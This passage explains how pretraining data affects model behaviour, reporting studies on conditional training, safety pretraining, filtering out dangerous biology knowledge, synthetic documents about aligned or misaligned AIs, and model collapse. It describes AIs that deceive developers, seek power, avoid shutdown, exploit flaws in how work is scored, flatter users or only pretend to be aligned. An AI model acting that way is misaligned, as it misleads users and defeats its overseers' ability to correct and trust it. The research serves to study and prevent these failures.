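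A lower sycophancy score can also mislead. A model that rarely changes its answer may simply give its first answer a larger lead over the alternatives, and it will then resist users equally whether they are right or wrong. Feedback that penalises only obvious flattery would miss other failures. Nicholls and colleagues found that some of the most harmful replies contained little praise and simply accepted the user's delusion and built on it.

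To tell whether training has fixed a failure or only hidden it, evaluators need to know more than the people whose ratings trained the model. They should also test the model with both correct and mistaken objections, comparing answers in which it had equal confidence. A model that has improved should change its answer more often when the user is right, while one that has only become firmer will change it less often whether the user is right or wrong.

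## Which failures could be prevented during pretraining instead?

Changing the pretraining text can prevent a model from learning a dangerous subject and make harmful replies rarer, even after some later fine-tuning. It helps much less with invented facts and the auto-suggestive error. Developers can remove text, rewrite or label it, or add text that shows the behavior they want.

Removing text from the pretraining data can keep a model from learning a subject or a style of writing. A model that has seen few insults should write fewer, and removing false statements could make common misconceptions rarer. But no filter would have prevented the invented birthdays in the earlier example, because all the training text there was true. Filtering can also introduce errors. A model may guess when a user asks about a subject that was removed, and keeping only accurate text can make the auto-suggestive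 error worse, as in the earlier example with four possible authors.

Rewriting keeps the subject but changes how the text presents it. Labelling leaves the text unchanged but marks it as good or bad, so the model can learn from bad text without imitating it. Both methods suit problems that a program can detect in a passage, such as insults or private addresses. Labels could also mark text that a model wrote, like the separate symbols Ortega and colleagues suggest for a model's own words. That would help with the auto-suggestive error only if the text later showed which of the model's guesses were right.

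Developers can add pretraining text that demonstrates behavior rare on the web, such as refusing a harmful request, correcting a user or revising an earlier step. Admitting ignorance is harder to teach this way, because the model may know more or less than the person who wrote "I don't know". Overconfidence and repetitive answers mostly appear during fine-tuning, so changing the pretraining text would not remove their main causes.

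### Labels in a small model

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment comparing labelling with filtering, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Programs, rather than human judges, scored sentences for offensive language or personal information, and lines of Python code for breaches of a style guide.

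Conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text, was the best of the five methods overall. When the finished model writes, the software starts it with the "good" marker. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it produced the model whose predictions differed most from those of a much stronger model. Conditional training did little harm to scores on language tests, although the model solved fewer programming problems than one with ordinary pretraining.

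Starting feedback earlier improved the score on personal information, where lower is better. The score was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth.

The same programs scored the training text and the models' output, so some of the measured improvement may reflect bad output that the programs missed. Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that provoke bad output, and after ten rounds the search was still finding prompts that provoked worse output. They fine-tuned the models on language tasks but then measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the output stayed cleaner after fine-tuning.

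### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined all three approaches in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it after further fine-tuning. Classifiers rated web text from 0 (harmless) to 5. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text rated 1 to 3 so that it explained the context and risks. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The team turned text rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles that explain why such requests are harmful.

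They also inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search method estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate continuation and discards the half with the highest estimates.

Before any fine-tuning, the standard model complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. Supervised fine-tuning with refusal examples lowered the rate for every model. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, the differences between the models returned.

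| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after arithmetic training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags and search | 8.4% |

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% suggests that a model trained without harmful text is worse at recognising a harmful request. The refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the moral lessons by 5.1, although the team credits the lessons with the largest improvement. The researchers added each kind of text on top of the last, so a different order might have changed these contributions.

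When the team introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the rate after the arithmetic training was about 30%. This fits the concern that refusal training can be shallow. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same kinds of rewritten and refusal text to study how early in pretraining to introduce them.

Scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of a model with ordinary pretraining. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in needless refusals, but they found no increase when they tested 300 harmless requests.

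### Removing a dangerous subject

Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". The strict filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of pretraining. In the final stage, a milder version kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless, so it removed 5% of documents instead of 9.4%.

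To measure what the models knew, the researchers used public test questions about related but harmless facts. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original four-option questions right, so they removed questions that a model could answer from the options alone. In a stricter version of the test, the model scored each answer without seeing the others, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Running the classifier used less than 1% of the training compute.

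The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful topic.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both further fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer. Adding documents with false biology gave no convincing extra protection. The team didn't turn the models into chat models, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary SFT and preference training would affect the result.

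Much of the difference between the filtering results of O'Brien and colleagues and those of Maini and colleagues is probably due to what they measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knew an answer, while Maini and colleagues tested whether it would go along with a request. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can't teach a model facts it never learned, but a few examples can change how it responds.

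### Text about how AI behaves

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, including in science fiction and in research papers about models that deceive their developers. If a chat model plays the character of an AI assistant, these descriptions could influence how it plays that character.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, along with stories about hostile intelligent machines. They trained the other models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. For some models, the AI in the documents chose what its developers would want, and for others it chose to deceive them, gain power or avoid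 being shut down.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 questions, and the remaining 1,503 had no matching documents. All models then went through SFT and DPO on data from Olmo 3. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The fine-tuned models were tested without a system prompt. "Late" means the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training.

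| Pretraining text | Base, matching questions | Base, other questions | Fine-tuned, matching | Fine-tuned, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned AIs added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned AIs added late | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Aligned AIs added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AIs added late | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

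On the matching questions, documents about aligned AIs lowered the rate by about 36 points in the base model and 22 points after fine-tuning. Removing AI discussion lowered it by 14 points in the base model and 4 points after fine-tuning. Documents added late had the strongest effect on the base models, but less than half of the benefit from late documents about aligned AIs remained after fine-tuning.

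After fine-tuning, the model given misaligned examples throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for fine-tuning to target. The result is compatible with those of *Safety Pretraining*, but it means bad examples don't always produce a worse finished model.

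The added documents reduced average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. When the aligned documents appeared throughout pretraining, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team trained only one per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The effect also survived more fine-tuning, though accounts differ on how much the rates changed. The paper reports that training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the rates roughly where they had been after DPO. An online post, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that such training moved models back towards their earlier rates. In both accounts, models pretrained on text about aligned AIs kept their advantage.

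The models had no reliable protection against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained four of them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four showed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful replies also behaves badly on unrelated questions. In experiments with artificial data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the mix of pretraining examples could affect how far such misalignment spread. As the share of one kind of example grew from 32.5% to 100%, the rate of misalignment in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but hardly changed on the easiest.

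### How much does pretraining matter for conduct?

Tice and colleagues conclude that developers should treat alignment as a goal of pretraining as well as fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a further reason. At the start of fine-tuning, a model could adopt the character of an aligned assistant or of one that only pretends to be aligned. If both give the same replies during training, they earn the same reward, so fine-tuning can't correct a model that has adopted the wrong one. What the model learned about AI assistants before fine-tuning might then determine which character it adopts.

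*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a post from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), had already disputed the importance of such text, calling pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. The post points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though fiction is full of hostile robots. It attributes unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy mainly to the rewards used in fine-tuning. It also predicts that reinforcement learning on difficult problems will become more important, because developers are spending a growing share of their compute on it and because it rewards success at a task above all else.

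AI Futures Project's main evidence is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The model then exploited such flaws more often. Later training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. AI Futures Project adds that the researchers introduced the documents through fine-tuning, which probably gave them more influence than they would have had in an ordinary pretraining corpus.

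The later results partly address this objection. Tice and colleagues added their documents during pretraining, and a large difference between the models remained after ordinary SFT and DPO. But they didn't use reinforcement learning, the stage that AI Futures Project expects to matter most. Their fine-tuning safety examples also dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, not with AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. Fine-tuning aimed at those problems might have removed more of the difference.

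Another comparison in the same paper also supports the sceptics. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the best model trained on ordinary text plus aligned documents made misaligned choices 9.3% of the time, while OLMo 2 7B, which was not trained on these documents, made them 7.7% of the time. The models differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that a developer can achieve a low rate of misaligned choices without adding aligned documents to pretraining.

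AI Futures Project also remarks that if bad stories can make an AI misaligned, a million stories about good AIs should do the opposite. Tice and colleagues tried something similar by adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The novels had far less effect than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest that too much of the novels' text is plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't apply the novels' lessons to such different situations.

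The evidence is strongest for the limited claim that concentrated text about how an AI should act can affect a small model's stated choices after SFT and DPO. Choosing between two described actions is much easier than acting well over a long task. The questions also covered sycophancy, but the main results combine all the topics, so they don't show whether the documents made the models less sycophantic. The results also don't suggest that one essay about dangerous AI would matter, since the added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens per model when they were included throughout pretraining.

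### When models learn from model-written text

Pretraining corpora increasingly contain text that models wrote, some of it added on purpose and some collected from the web. Ortega and colleagues warned that a model which learns from its own output will confirm its errors. The pretraining loss shows why. If a model assigns probability p(x) to each text x and trains on an unfiltered sample of its own writing, the average change in its parameters is proportional to

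Σₓ p(x) ∇ ln p(x) = Σₓ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average update is zero. If a model gives a false birthday 20% of the time, that birthday appears in 20% of the relevant text, so training on the text doesn't, on average, change how often the model gives it.

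Any sample also differs from the average by chance, and these differences can accumulate. Suppose a fact appears in one text in 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 generated texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a model that only copied the frequencies in those texts would never produce it again.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this loss, which they call model collapse, in 2024. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the output later became narrow and strange. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on 10% of the original human text, quality declined only slightly.

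Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in the same year that new text usually joins older text instead of replacing it. In a simple regression problem, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one replaces the data. If every generation adds an equal amount to the existing data, the error after n generations is at most

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

times the error after one. After ten generations, this is about 1.55 times, compared with 10 times when the data are replaced. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories.

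Later work qualified this reassurance. Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even a small fixed share of lower-quality synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Feng and colleagues found that using a verifier to select the better outputs can prevent collapse, even if the verifier makes some mistakes.

Synthetic text that developers add deliberately also differs from a web full of unchecked replies because people select it. Olmo 3's midtraining data and the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining* came from models, but people chose what those models should write and what to keep. Such text can teach a model a useful form of reply or a better way to reason without causing collapse.

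Mixing human text into the pretraining data does more to preserve variety than accuracy. Old pages that don't name the author of an obscure paper can't correct a new page that names the wrong person. A filter that selects for fluent, consistent writing may keep a page that wrongly names Maxwell as the author and then describes his career, while checking the name against the paper's title page would remove the page.
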